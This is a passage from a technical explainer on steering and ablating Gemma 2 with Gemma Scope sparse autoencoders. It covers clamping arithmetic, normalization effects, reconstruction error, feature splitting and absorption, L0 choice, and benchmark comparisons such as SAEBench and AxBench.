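Suppose $e_j \cdot d_i$ is 0.15. Clamping latent $i$ from 12 to 100 raises latent $j$'s score by 88 × 0.15 = 13.2. If the score was −2, it rises to 11.2. With a threshold of 8, latent $j$ would then be active when the edited activation is encoded, even though the edit targeted only latent $i$. The clamp to −20 lowers latent $j$'s score by 4.8, which would switch it off if its score had been 10. Ablation lowers the score by only 1.8.

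An overlap of 0.15 is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If the encoder patterns were random and of length 1, the clamp to 100 would shift most scores by less than 2 in either direction. An overlap much larger than 0.02 suggests that the two latents respond to related things. For example, a strong clamp on a latent for Marxism might also raise latents for trade unions or Russian history.

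The second latent switches on in the SAE, which isn't part of Gemma 2, but this is a sign of a more general problem. Later layers apply their own weights to the activation, and $d_i$ can overlap with the weights for several concepts, so even an edit confined to $d_i$ can affect more than one of them.

Nearly perpendicular decoder directions don't guarantee independent effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a test on a Gemma model with three latents whose directions had cosine similarities between −0.015 and 0.005. Amplifying all three at a strength of 200 made 58.3 per cent of the outputs on control prompts degenerate. The combined edit had a length of about 345, and edits of that length in random directions made only 1.7 per cent of outputs degenerate, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Random directions are a lenient comparison, though, because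 a model may be fairly insensitive to directions it never uses. The test therefore doesn't show whether the harm came from combining the three latents or from pushing that far along directions the model does use.

### When clamping and adding differ

Clamping a latent to 100 and adding 100 to it have the same effect on a token where the latent is inactive. If the latent is already at 12, clamping raises it by 88, while adding raises it by 100. The difference always equals the latent's existing activation, so it matters less when the chosen value is larger.

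The difference between adding and clamping may grow during text generation. Once a steered model starts writing about the concept, the latent becomes active on the new tokens on its own. Adding puts the full chosen amount on top of that activation, while clamping adds only the difference between that activation and the target value. Clamping should therefore be less prone to runaway repetition, at least for latents that are strongly active on the text that steering produces. For latents that are only weakly active on that text, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

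Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamped latents in Gemma 2 9B with the error term added back. They tested the method on AxBench, a steering benchmark on which prompting had beaten SAEs, and scored almost as well as LoRA, a light form of finetuning. But they also chose latents in a new way and tuned the strength separately for each one, so their score doesn't show how much clamping contributed.

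### How the site changes an edit

The identity describes the activation at the site where the edit happens. What reaches the rest of the model depends on where Gemma 2 normalizes its vectors. It uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

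RMSNorm rescales an activation to a fixed length, then multiplies each component by a learned gain. Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm at the start and end of every attention and MLP block, and Lieberum and colleagues placed their SAEs at different points relative to it.

An edit to the residual stream changes the running total directly and stays in it unless later layers cancel it. The next layer's attention reads a normalized copy of the stream. In the worked example, the clamp to 100 increases the activation's length from 150 to 179.9, so normalization scales the whole vector down more, and everything at right angles to $d_i$ reaches the attention heads at about 83 per cent of its usual strength. The edited component rises more than eightfold in the stream but about sevenfold in the normalized copy.

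Stronger edits weaken the other information in the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. In an activation of length 150, a clamp to 575 would leave the remaining components at a quarter of their usual strength. Activations may be longer in the layers they edited, 17 and 32, which would make the effect milder. A simple explanation for why strongly edited models stray from the question is that the next layer receives little of the information needed to answer it.

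The **MLP output** SAE reads its vector after the block's final normalization, so an edit enters the residual stream without being rescaled. Adding 50 units of a direction here has exactly the same effect as adding them to the residual stream at the end of the layer. Ablation has a different effect at the two sites, because here it removes only what this layer's MLP added and leaves whatever earlier layers added for the same concept. This makes the MLP output better suited to studying what one layer contributes than to removing a concept from the model.

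**Attention output.** If $o$ is the concatenated output of the heads, $W_O$ is the matrix that mixes them and $\delta$ is the change in the latent's strength, the layer adds

$$\text{RMSNorm}\big(W_O\,(o + \delta\,d_i)\big)$$

to the residual stream. The matrix may stretch or shrink the direction, so two latents clamped by the same amount can have very different effects. The normalization then puts a ceiling on the edit. Since its output has a fixed length apart from the gains, a stronger clamp can turn the layer's contribution toward the latent's direction but can't keep making it longer. Beyond some point, doubling the strength changes almost nothing. Ablation has the opposite side effect: if the latent made up much of the output, the normalization enlarges what remains.

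The choice of layer matters as well as the site. Feldman and colleagues added latents to the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B chat model and scored how steadily the concept's presence in the generated text increased with steering strength. The average scores were 0.44, 1.71 and 0.92. Another language model rated the text's coherence at 2.59, 2.41 and 2.51 out of 3, so layer 20 gave much better control with slightly less coherent text. They selected the latents by hand, and the dictionaries differ between layers, so depth may not account for all of the difference.

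### Which tokens to edit

An edit to one token can change the model's predictions only at that token and later ones, because attention does not draw on later tokens. Editing only the final token of a prompt is the narrowest choice, and editing every token is the broadest.

Guo and colleagues steer at the final position and ablate at every position except the first. Ablating at more positions matters because a latent that is inactive on the last token can still affect the answer. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, for instance, a latent might be active only on the tower's name, so ablating it on the final token alone would do nothing.

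An edit meant to steer a chat model's reply can be applied to the activations at the user's tokens, the reply's tokens or both. Editing at the user's tokens also changes how the model interprets the message, so it may answer a different question from the one the user asked. Editing only at the reply's tokens avoids this but steers the reply less strongly.

Practice also differs on the beginning-of-sequence marker, which the SAEs never trained on. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the latent there too, along with every other token. With the error term added back, the SAE's bad reconstruction of the marker cancels out, and the activation still moves only along $d_i$. But the size of the move depends on the latent's original strength, which is meaningless on this token. If that strength is 300, a clamp to 100 pushes the activation *away* from the concept.

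### Choosing a strength

Researchers usually set strengths in one of three ways. The simplest is to try several raw values and keep the best. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) added 50 units at layer 20 of the 9B chat model, a value chosen after testing on 250 prompts. A raw value like this doesn't carry over to other dictionaries.

Multiples of the largest activation observed for the latent are also common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used twice the maximum found in a collection of reasoning text, on the newer Gemma 3 12B. This method accounts for some latents normally having much higher activations than others, and it makes clear when an edit exceeds anything observed in real text. However, the maximum depends on the text searched, and a single unusual token can determine it.

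Feldman and colleagues scale the strength to the length of each token's activation, adding $\alpha \lVert x \rVert$ units of the direction. For an activation of length 150, $\alpha = 0.2$ means 30 units and $\alpha = 0.35$ means 52.5. In one example, they steer the 9B chat model with a layer-20 latent for Marxism as it responds to a governor's campaign advertisement. The model praises a politician who is "fighting for the working class" at 0.2 and calls for a "fight against capitalism" at 0.35. The relative size of the edit is the same on every token, which makes layers and models easier to compare, but the method does not account for the latent's normal range.

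### How far the size of an edit predicts its effect

None of these scales measures how strongly the model responds. For a small edit, calculus gives an estimate. If $F$ is some output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and $\nabla F$ is its gradient at the activation, then

$$F(x') - F(x) \approx (a - f_i)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F$$

The effect of an edit depends on its size and on how sensitive the model is to changes along the latent's direction. Even a large edit has little effect if the model is insensitive to changes in that direction.

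In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how strongly their activity correlated with the model's answers across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit moved the activation only a quarter as far. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

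Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, including Gemma 2, the gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where the ablation had any effect. Predictions from a linear fit between the latent's strength and the output were right in 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The gradient needs only one backward pass per prompt, so checking it before choosing a latent to edit takes little compute. The estimate is local, however, so a clamp that moves an activation by more than half its length can take the model well outside the region where the estimate holds.

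## What the dictionaries miss, split or merge

The formulas for an edit use a latent's direction whether or not it corresponds to a single concept. A dictionary may have no latent for a concept, or several latents that each cover part of it. One latent can also blend concepts that tend to occur together. Researchers have measured these faults in Gemma Scope or in similar SAEs for Gemma 2.

### What the error term holds

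An edit that adds the error term back also preserves everything the SAE failed to represent. If a concept is mostly in that term, the dictionary has no latent that can remove it.

In the layer-12 dictionary discussed earlier, the error makes up about 15 per cent of an activation's squared length. Such errors harm predictions most in the residual stream, which feeds every later layer. Lieberum and colleagues note that, similarly, replacing the whole stream with its average harms the model far more than replacing one layer's contribution with its average.

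The Gemma Scope paper plots delta loss as curves, without a table of values, and the results vary with the type of text. Of the types tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The researchers suspect that the training text was mostly English, which would explain the Europarl result. Reconstruction error is also close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and rises quickly after that, so a dictionary can look better on short test prompts than it would on a long document.

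Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined what the error vectors contain in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. From 300 passages, they kept only the tokens after position 200 to avoid the easy early ones, which left about 247,000 activations. They then fitted a linear map from each activation to its error vector and tested it on held-out activations.

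The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary, and about half in a typical case. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the dictionary has no latent that covers a direction $u$ of length 1. The SAE then loses the activation's whole component along $u$, so the error contains

$$(u \cdot x)\,u$$

which is a linear function of $x$. A high score is what one would expect if the SAE were leaving out whole directions, or whole groups of them. Engels and colleagues also checked a duller explanation. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, so the map might merely have been scaling them back up. In that case its predictions would have pointed the same way as the activations, but the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.5.

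The predictable part of the error shrinks in wider dictionaries, presumably because they have learned some of the missing directions. In layer 12 of 2B and layer 20 of 9B, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance across the available widths when L0 was fixed, but fell when L0 rose. In other layers, the nonlinear part declined somewhat with width, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

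The encoder may cause some of the error, because it quickly evaluates each latent separately and could select the wrong ones. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder's directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents. This reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part barely changed.

They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error from one layer-20 dictionary. The SAE for the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These gaps are modest and come from a single dictionary, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered concepts. The nonlinear part still affects the model's performance, since adding either part back to the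 reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

If someone can't find a latent for a concept, a wider dictionary is worth trying, but it may not help. Most of the tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are also reconstructed badly by a large one, and if the trend continues, some of the error might persist at any width.

### Wider dictionaries and split latents

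Lieberum and colleagues trained residual stream dictionaries for layer 12 of 2B and layer 20 of 9B at every doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, with matching sparsity settings, so that researchers could study the effect of width. Wider dictionaries give better reconstructions, which on its own would favor always using the widest one.

Latents tend to be active less often in wider dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent was active over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that most of the distribution moved toward lower frequencies as width increased, though a small cluster of extremely frequent latents remained. Some of the rarer latents represent concepts that the narrower dictionary lacked. Others represent parts of a concept it already had, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics in a narrow dictionary might become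 separate latents for algebra and geometry in a wider one.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a concept split between two latents in a layer-0 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7,112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7,657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Ablating only the first would leave the model's information about the letter intact on every capitalized word, so an editor has to find both to remove the concept.

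They detect splits with k-sparse probing, in which they train a simple classifier to recognize a concept from the k most useful latents, then check whether adding one more latent helps. They score the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of tokens with the concept that it flags) and has a maximum of 1. They count a rise of more than 0.03 as a split. A second latent raises the score noticeably for "L" but adds almost nothing for "N". By this measure, dictionaries with a lower L0 split letters more often.

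Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, because the fragments are still easy to identify and the narrower latents are more useful for some purposes. That view is reasonable for letters of the alphabet, where labelled examples are easy to produce and a classifier can show when the list of latents is nearly complete. Someone trying to remove a vaguer concept, such as flattery, would have to build a labelled dataset before they could run the same check.

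Wide dictionaries can also merge concepts. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes them to use single latents for frequent combinations of concepts, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than several. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. The new SAE split a latent for Einstein into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Turning up a merged latent like this one would push the model toward all its components at once.

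### The letter S and the word "short"

Absorption is a more troublesome form of splitting, in which a general latent seems to keep its meaning but does not activate on particular words that fit it. Chanin and colleagues studied it with spelling because the right answer is always clear. They gave the 2B base model a few worked examples and then a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at the word itself. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. They treated the probe's direction as the model's direction for that letter and looked for the latent that matched it best.

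Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but none of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the probes. Latents in low-L0 dictionaries tended to have good precision and poor recall, while those in high-L0 dictionaries tended to have the reverse.

In a layer-3 dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6,510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, and someone browsing its strongest examples would probably label it that way. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe for S classifies it correctly. Latent 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6,510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation.

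The table shows an example of this with invented strengths. The similarities are the reported 0.12 for latent 1,085 and the implied 0.6 for latent 6,510.

| | A typical S word | "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of latent 6,510 ("starts with S") | 4 | 0 |
| Strength of latent 1,085 ("short") | 0 | 20 |
| Amount they add along the S direction | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 |
| Amount left after ablating 6,510 | 0 | 2.4 |
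| Amount left after ablating 1,085 | 2.4 | 0 |

Ablating latent 6,510 changes nothing on "short", because its strength there is already zero. A researcher who used this ablation to test whether the model relies on the first letter would find that the model still answers correctly, and might conclude that it gets the answer some other way. The gradient estimate from the previous section would be equally misleading, since it multiplies the gradient by a change of zero. Conditional clamping also has no effect here, because it acts only where the latent is active.

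Ablating latent 1,085 removes both the letter S and the word "short". The edit has length 20, but its component along the S direction is only 2.4. The perpendicular component has length $\sqrt{20^2 - 2.4^2} \approx 19.9$ and presumably carries whatever else the latent represents about "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the small component along S. They measured how far the model's preference for the right letter exceeded its average preference for the other 25, and ablated the latents active on "short" one at a time. Latent 1,085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant. This is unusually good causal evidence about what a latent contains.

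Absorption interferes less with steering upward, which adds a latent's decoder direction to an activation without using the encoder. When Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an artificial setting, the general latent kept the right decoder direction and only its encoder had a gap, so adding that direction would still push toward the right concept.

### Why training produces the gap

Absorption follows from the training objective. Let $u_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $u_2$ the direction for everything specific to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Whenever $u_2$ is present, $u_1$ is present too. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents and an absorption level $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

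| | Encoder pattern | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $u_1 - \delta u_2$ | $u_1$ |
| Specific latent | $u_2$ | $u_2 + \delta u_1$ |

On an S word other than "short", the activation is $u_1$. The general latent has strength 1, the specific one has strength 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short" the activation is $u_1 + u_2$, and the strengths are $1 - \delta$ and 1. The decoder then gives

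$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2$$

which is also exact, whatever the value of $\delta$. The two strengths on "short" sum to $2 - \delta$, however, so a penalty on that sum is lowest at full absorption. Reconstruction error can't oppose the change because it stays at zero throughout.

Gemma Scope's penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. In this example, the count stays at two until the general latent drops below its threshold, then falls to one. The penalty drops all at once, but it still favours absorption.

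The artificial experiment used four concepts. When all of them occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one concept could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the table. To make the experiment more realistic, Chanin and colleagues also let the general concept vary in strength. The general latent then stayed weakly active, at about a fifth of its normal value, in some cases where both concepts were present. They call this partial absorption, and it also appeared when the specific concept occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time.

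Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no obvious pattern by layer. Their measure probably understates absorption because it counts a case only if the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word no longer affect the answer.

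The experiments cover only first letters. The mechanism should apply wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", but these rates don't indicate how often a latent for deception, for example, fails to activate when it should. Spelling may be an extreme case, since a latent for any common word could absorb the feature for that word's first letter.

### How many latents should be active

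Low L0 makes splitting and absorption worse. *Sparse but Wrong*, which Chanin also co-wrote, argues more generally that L0 has a correct range for a given model and training text, and that an SAE outside that range learns mixed directions. Researchers had mostly treated L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values easier to interpret and higher ones more accurate.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with artificial data whose true concepts are known. Each of five concepts was present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average, and the first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, the latents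 picked up a negative amount of that direction instead.

Training does this because an SAE with too few active latents has to leave something out, and the resulting error is smaller if a latent includes a little of a concept that usually occurs with its own. In a larger example with 50 concepts, an average of 11 were present at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

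Too high an L0 also mixes concepts, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5. Starting training at a high L0 and lowering it to 11 still gave correct latents, but starting low and raising it did not fully repair the damaged ones.

If Gemma Scope's latents are mixed in this way, clamping one changes several concepts at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a direction that combines a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish, which no single token would ever represent together. A latent for French poetry might likewise contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", and a negative amount of a concept may not mean anything to the model. They suspect that this mixing helps explain disappointing steering results, but they didn't test this with a steering experiment.

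Real models don't come with a list of true concepts, so the researchers needed an indirect measure. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, reasoning that latents which mix in the same concepts will overlap more. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. They trained their own SAEs on 2B, with 32,768 latents, and found that the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy at recognizing concepts from a few latents also peaked at an L0 of around 200.

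That is well above the L0 of 71 in Neuronpedia's demo dictionary and the 100 or so in SAELens's defaults. But the evidence against these dictionaries is indirect. The SAEs in the experiments were trained with other methods and on at most 1 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. For one layer of 2B, the overlap measure barely changed over a wide range of L0, and the paper recommends it more for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding the best one.

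Other measurements support a lower L0. In the spelling experiments, the cleanest first-letter latents came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because results varied by letter. A higher L0 would also tend to weaken the effect of editing any one latent. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributes to the model's prediction and found that the influence was spread more evenly when more latents were active, especially in the residual stream.

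The dispute is unsettled, but researchers can easily check how far it affects a given edit. They can look for the same concept in one of Gemma Scope's denser dictionaries, with an L0 of about 200, and repeat the experiment. The latent numbers will differ between the two dictionaries.

### Base dictionaries on a chat model

A dictionary trained on the base model can also have gaps when applied to the chat model. In the 9B test described earlier, base SAEs came closer to chat SAEs on loss than on variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the base SAEs miss some chat-specific concepts that have little effect on the next token.

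If that's right, delta loss is a poor guide for editing behaviour that instruction training introduced. A concept that determines whether the model refuses a request might matter at only a few points in a response, so an average over all tokens would barely change if the dictionary missed it. The variance score is more likely to show that something is missing, but it doesn't identify the missing concept.

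The comparison may also make the base SAEs look closer to ideal than they are, because the chat SAEs may themselves lack some chat-specific concepts. Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was web pages and code instead of conversations. They used the same pretraining documents as for the other dictionaries and placed the markers for a user's turn and a model's reply around them. They suggest finetuning the dictionaries on real chats if someone needs lower error.

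On users' messages, splicing in a base SAE's reconstruction sometimes even lowered the chat model's loss. Instruction training teaches a model to write replies, not to predict what users will type, so the chat model isn't particularly good at predicting users' messages, and a distorted activation can happen to improve its predictions. Delta loss on those tokens is therefore not a useful measure of a dictionary's quality. The variance scores for the 2B chat model also come from users' messages, so they don't show how well base SAEs handle its replies.

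A simple mismatch in scale does not seem to account for any of the gap. When Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's, L0 fell but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse.

### SAEBench and the value of reconstruction scores

A dictionary can have all these faults and still reconstruct well, and in the idealized case absorption does not affect reconstruction at all. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested how well reconstruction predicts other measures of quality. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same data, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They also ran the benchmark on some Gemma Scope dictionaries.

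The benchmark has eight measures. Four of them look at reconstruction, absorption, automated interpretability and how well single latents detect known concepts. The other four change latents and check the result:

| Test | What the edit does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Copies selected latent values from one entity to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris | The model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French |
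| Spurious correlation removal | Ablates latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, that a classifier of professions has learned to use | The classifier gets better at recognizing professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablates the latents most relevant to one class | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |
| Unlearning | Clamps latents for hazardous biology to negative values | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |

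Reconstruction did not reliably predict success at these tasks. At an L0 below 100, the BatchTopK SAE design reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK and JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at separate levels, came fifth of seven. Yet in the usual range of L0 they were the best design on RAVEL, on both tests that use classifiers, on absorption and on detecting concepts. Although reconstruction couldn't rank the good designs, it could identify the outdated plain ReLU SAEs, which came last on it and also did worse than every other design on absorption and on three of the four editing tests.

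Width gave a similar result. Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but for most designs they did worse at removing a spurious cue with a fixed number of ablations. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this was only because ablating 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a large dictionary. They varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, and the wider dictionaries still did worse. They suspect splitting and absorption, which would fit the spelling results. But SAEs of every width were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the widest may also have needed longer training.

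The best L0 depended on the task. Results on RAVEL and the class-by-class ablations were best at values above 400, removing a spurious cue worked best at moderate values, and interpretability was often better at low ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise across several uses, a range that covers the dictionaries people usually pick from Gemma Scope. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests about 200, but that figure is an attempt to find the L0 at which latents mix the least, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

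Two of these editing tests apply classifiers directly to edited activations and never run the rest of Gemma 2, so they measure whether a concept's latents are complete and separate, not what the model would write. The RAVEL and unlearning tests do run the model. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues left out the error term because adding it back lowered the scores, often by about 0.02. This may be because some information about Paris remains in the error term and counteracts the edit. The unlearning test used only one set of questions because the 2B model answered the others too poorly for a loss of knowledge to show.

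## Steering text toward a concept: choosing latents and comparing with prompting

To steer Gemma 2 toward a concept such as weddings, a user has to choose a latent and then a steering strength. Even the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries contain 16,384 latents. Most people search the automatic labels. Others use labelled examples of the concept, or briefly increase each candidate latent's activation and check how the model's predictions change. These methods often favour different latents, and published conclusions about SAE steering depend heavily on which selection method the researchers used.

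### Labels made from what activates a latent

Neuronpedia's labels are short descriptions written by a language model that is shown the passages on which a latent is strongest. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used the labels of four Gemma Scope dictionaries as they stood in November 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two inexpensive OpenAI models, had written most of them. Wu and colleagues say that the labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. That seems likely when a model works from a few short passages, because a repeated word is the easiest thing to notice in them.

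Labels also overlap. In layer 20 of 2B, one latent is labeled "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and another "terms related to programming errors and error handling", and at least three more have labels about errors or warnings in code. A user who wants the model to bring up software errors can't tell from the labels which of these latents to raise.

A researcher who has example texts with and without a concept can choose the latent that best separates them, instead of relying on the latents' labels. Wu and colleagues tried this with 144 examples for each concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Latents chosen by their Neuronpedia labels averaged 0.695, and latents chosen from examples averaged 0.917. But the latents chosen from examples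 steered no better, averaging 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.165 for those chosen by label.

### Why a latent that detects a concept may not cause it

A latent's encoder detects the concept, but an edit adds the latent's decoder direction, which later layers may use for something other than writing about the concept. A latent often carries information about the word the model has just read, especially in the early layers. Raising such a latent makes the model continue as if it had just read that word.

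*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes latent 9,508 in layer 8 of 2B, which is active on the word "primary". Raising it strongly after the opening "She saw a" made the model repeatedly write "school", a word that naturally follows "primary". *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a similar case in layer 12. Latent 12,904 is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January", and raising it makes the model write the digits of years. Labels describing what activates these latents would be accurate, but a user who relied on them for steering would get schools and years instead of the labeled concepts.

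Arad and colleagues designed two scores to tell these roles apart. Both start with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix Gemma 2 uses to score tokens after its last layer. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are those the latent should promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged.

The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear among those 20. For latent 9,508 it is 0.82. The output score comes from an experiment. Arad and colleagues run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent by ten times the value of whichever latent is strongest there. They then find the token among the 20 that the model ranks highest. If its rank is $r$ and its probability is $p$, the rank-weighted probability is

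$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the output score is the change that the edit makes:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank hardly affects the score in practice. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can't rank lower than 100th, and with roughly 256,000 tokens the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996. So the output score is almost equal to the highest probability that the model, when steered strongly, assigns to any of the latent's 20 tokens. Latent 9,508 scores 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 whose top tokens are all forms of "hair" scores 0.81, although its input score is 0. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

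Computing the score takes about six seconds per latent on one A40 graphics card and requires no examples of the concept. Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

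A few latents scored high on both and were poor candidates for steering. One in layer 18 has forms of "contact" as its top tokens, and raising it filled the text with the word "lenses". The direction promotes words related to "contact", but it also seems to make the model act as if "contact" has just occurred.

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered the model's continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted how often the latent's 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens of text. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the latents and raised the average by around 0.4. Random subsets of the same size did not improve it. The filter also helped among late layers alone, where the unfiltered average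 was about 0.8, so its benefit does not come only from favouring latents in late layers.

This test is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. A latent that makes one of them likely after one prompt will tend to produce them after others. The score could also undervalue a latent for a broad concept that steers a whole paragraph without making any particular word likely next. A stronger test needs a target that doesn't come from the latent's own token list.

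### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to provide such targets on a large scale and to compare SAEs with prompting and finetuning. They sampled 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four dictionaries, covering layers 10 and 20 of the 2B chat model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B chat model, and used each label as a target concept. To steer with the SAE, they took the latent with that label and added a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream.

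The other methods learned the concept from its label. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model being steered generated 72 ordinary responses for contrast. This cost less than a cent per concept. For the prompting method, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction for the model to refer to the concept even where it seemed out of place, and Wu and colleagues put this instruction before each request.

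Every method then had to get the concept into answers to everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, an existing test set. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{c} + \tfrac{1}{i} + \tfrac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give examples that show how strict it is. When they raised a latent for alcohol, the 9B chat model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. The answer lost one point for fluency and scored 1.5 overall. When they raised a latent for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got full marks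 for the concept but zero overall because it ignored the question.

Steering strength greatly affects this kind of score, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best strength and reported the result on five others. They set an SAE latent's strength as a multiple of the largest activation that Neuronpedia lists for it. The table gives average steering scores, and detection scores for the methods that can also detect concepts.

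| Method | Steering, average | Detection (AUROC) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
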